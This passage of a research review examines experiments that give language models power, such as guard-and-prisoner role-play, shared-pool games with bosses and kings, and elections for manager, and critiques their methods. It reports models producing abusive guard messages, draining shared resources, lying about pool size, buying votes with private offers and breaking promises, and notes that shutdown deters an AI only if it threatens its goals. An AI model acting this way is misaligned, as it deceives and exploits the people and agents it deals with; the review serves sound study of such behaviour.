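The opportunity explanation applies most easily to AI, because any agent that pursues a goal can respond to what a situation lets it gain. But the deterrents may not carry over. Mayors fear prison and losing elections, while the prospect of retraining or shutdown would deter an AI system only if these interfered with its goals.

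A model that behaves like a person in one experiment may not do so in the next. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that different models gave very different responses to new questions, and they advise researchers to check models against human answers in each new application. For *CogGym* (2026), a project that compares people and AI models on published experiments, researchers repeated 15 experiments with 521 people. The new human averages explained 84 per cent of the variation in the original ones, compared with 62 per cent for the responses of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

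### Language models as prison guards

Since 2024, researchers have tested AI systems more directly by giving language models power over one another. Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, based their experiment on the Stanford study. One model played a guard whose goal was to maintain order and control. Another played a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The researchers ran 2,000 conversations with five models, but two kept confusing the roles or speaking out of turn. The main analysis uses 993 conversations from the other three.

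Campedelli and colleagues told some of the models playing guards to be abusive and others to be respectful, and gave the rest no personality. Software rated each message for toxicity. Compared with guards given no personality, abusive guards raised the share of toxic messages in a conversation by about 25 percentage points, and respectful guards lowered it by about 12. Toxic messages also appeared when neither model had an assigned personality. The researchers conclude that assigning the roles was enough to produce antisocial behaviour.

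That conclusion has the same weakness as the original Stanford claim. Every conversation had a guard and a prisoner, so there was no comparison with two models of equal rank that disagreed. The word "guard" also carries associations from a great deal of fiction and journalism, and half of the prompts warned that the conversation might include toxic or abusive language. The large effect of a short personality description suggests that the models were mostly playing their assigned characters.

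Several guards at Stanford grew harsher over the week, whereas toxicity in these conversations usually stayed level or peaked early and then fell. The AI guards also could only talk. They couldn't withhold food or deprive a prisoner of sleep, so the experiment measured hostile language rather than the abuse of real control.

### Language models as bosses and kings

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a pool of $120 in imaginary money for up to 12 rounds. In each round, the copies took money from the pool, and whatever was left then doubled, up to $120. If less than $12 was left, the pool collapsed and the game ended. Each copy's payoff for the round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained.

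In the equal version, all four players chose at the same time and could each take up to $30. A boss had the same limit but chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. A king also chose last and could take everything that was left. In the final version, the king also told the others the size of the pool and could lie about it. Borah tested eleven models. For each of the six in the main analysis, the table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

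| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 30 | 27 | 14 | 7 | 4 |

Unequal power clearly made the pool more likely to collapse. It is less clear that it made the models selfish, because even a completely selfish king could have earned far more by taking less. GPT-4o-mini's kings took $72.60 on average in the first round, almost everything the peasants had left. This earned them about $25 and ended the game. A king who took $15 would have earned about $20, and the pool would have refilled. If the peasants had carried on as before, the king could have repeated this in every round and earned about $240 in total.

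The survival figures measure foresight at least as much as benevolence, so a surviving pool is not evidence of kindness. In the runs that Borah shows in detail, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little until the last round, then took a large share when there were no later rounds to preserve the pool for. A patient but selfish player would do the same.

In four of the six models, workers under a boss took more than their fair share much more often than players in the equal game did. For o3, the share of turns on which this happened rose from 9 to 38 per cent. This resembles Schaerer and colleagues' finding that unequal relationships can affect both sides. It also means the boss was not always solely to blame when a pool collapsed.

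Borah also compares the models with 19 human kings from an earlier experiment, and reports that in the first round GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 and the human kings took $18.16. But Borah reports that the human peasants had left only $13.41 in the pool, and a king cannot take more than the pool contains. The $13.41 may be an average per person. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the claim that GPT-4o behaved much like a human king cannot be relied on.

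### Language models that compete to be manager

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) examines how models get power as well as how they use it. Five models each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60 per cent before the researchers divided it equally. A manager could see what each model had contributed and punish or reward it. In most versions of the game, the group elected a manager every five rounds, and candidates could send private messages offering favours for votes.

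The researchers varied whether the manager earned a salary of five tokens per round. In a separate test, they varied whether everyone could see the manager's punishments or the target lost tokens without learning who was responsible. The table shows private deal offers per 100 turns and the percentage of messages promising a contribution that the sender then failed to match.

| Model | Offers, no salary | Offers, salary | Broken promises, open punishment | Broken promises, anonymous punishment |
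|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 2.4% |

Five of the six models made more offers when the job paid, and offers became less common when the job cost tokens. But every model had been prompted to maximise its own earnings, and the salary made the manager's job a way to do that. The result fits Carlsmith's view that agents will seek power when it serves their goals, but it isn't evidence that the models liked power. GPT-4o also shows that a model won't necessarily campaign for a job just because it pays.

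Seyedin and colleagues interpret the last two columns as evidence that honesty depends on accountability. But anonymity hid who had imposed a punishment, while the manager could still see what everyone contributed, so the comparison does not test whether a powerful agent behaves worse when nobody is watching. The differences are also small, and the researchers give no estimates of uncertainty. Each condition had five trials and about 500 turns, so a rate of 2 per cent means ten messages at most.

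### Whether the models are repeating famous studies

A language model may have been trained on descriptions of an experiment, including its results, before taking part in it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested how much this matters using Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In the original, people said which of several lines matched another in length after hearing other members of the group give the same wrong answer. About a third of their answers went along with the group.

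Bose gave this task to three models. None of them followed the group when the prompt did not name the experiment, even with Asch's own materials. When the prompt named it, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B followed the group 83 per cent of the time, sometimes after stating the right answer. With invented symbols in place of lines, it did so 39 per cent of the time. The other two models still almost never conformed. Naming a famous study can therefore be enough to make some models reproduce its result.

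The prison simulation included a similar comparison, because only some of its prompts mentioned the Stanford study. Mentioning it had only a minor effect on toxicity, which is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that the name alone triggers the behaviour. But a model can recognise a guard and a prisoner without the name, and it may have learned from many stories that guards are cruel.

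The evidence for the king game is better, because Borah repeated the game with two models after replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels such as "Agent D". GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool almost immediately in all five runs, and GPT-4o still kept it going for all 12 rounds, so these models were evidently responding to the rules of the game and not to stories about greedy kings.

*CogGym* offers some further reassurance. When researchers showed models the materials from published experiments and asked for the paper's title, open-weight models (those anyone can download) gave the exact title 0.11 per cent of the time and proprietary models 3.26 per cent. Recognising a study did not seem to affect how closely a model matched the human results. But asking for the exact title is a strict test, because a model could easily recognise the Stanford Prison Experiment without knowing that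 the 1973 paper was called *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*.

Findings that failed to replicate could provide a better test. In the sarcastic-email task, for example, the effect of recalling power disappeared in a large replication. Researchers could give language models this task with a new story in place of the restaurant one. If the models showed the original effect, they would be reproducing what psychologists once believed about power rather than how people behave.
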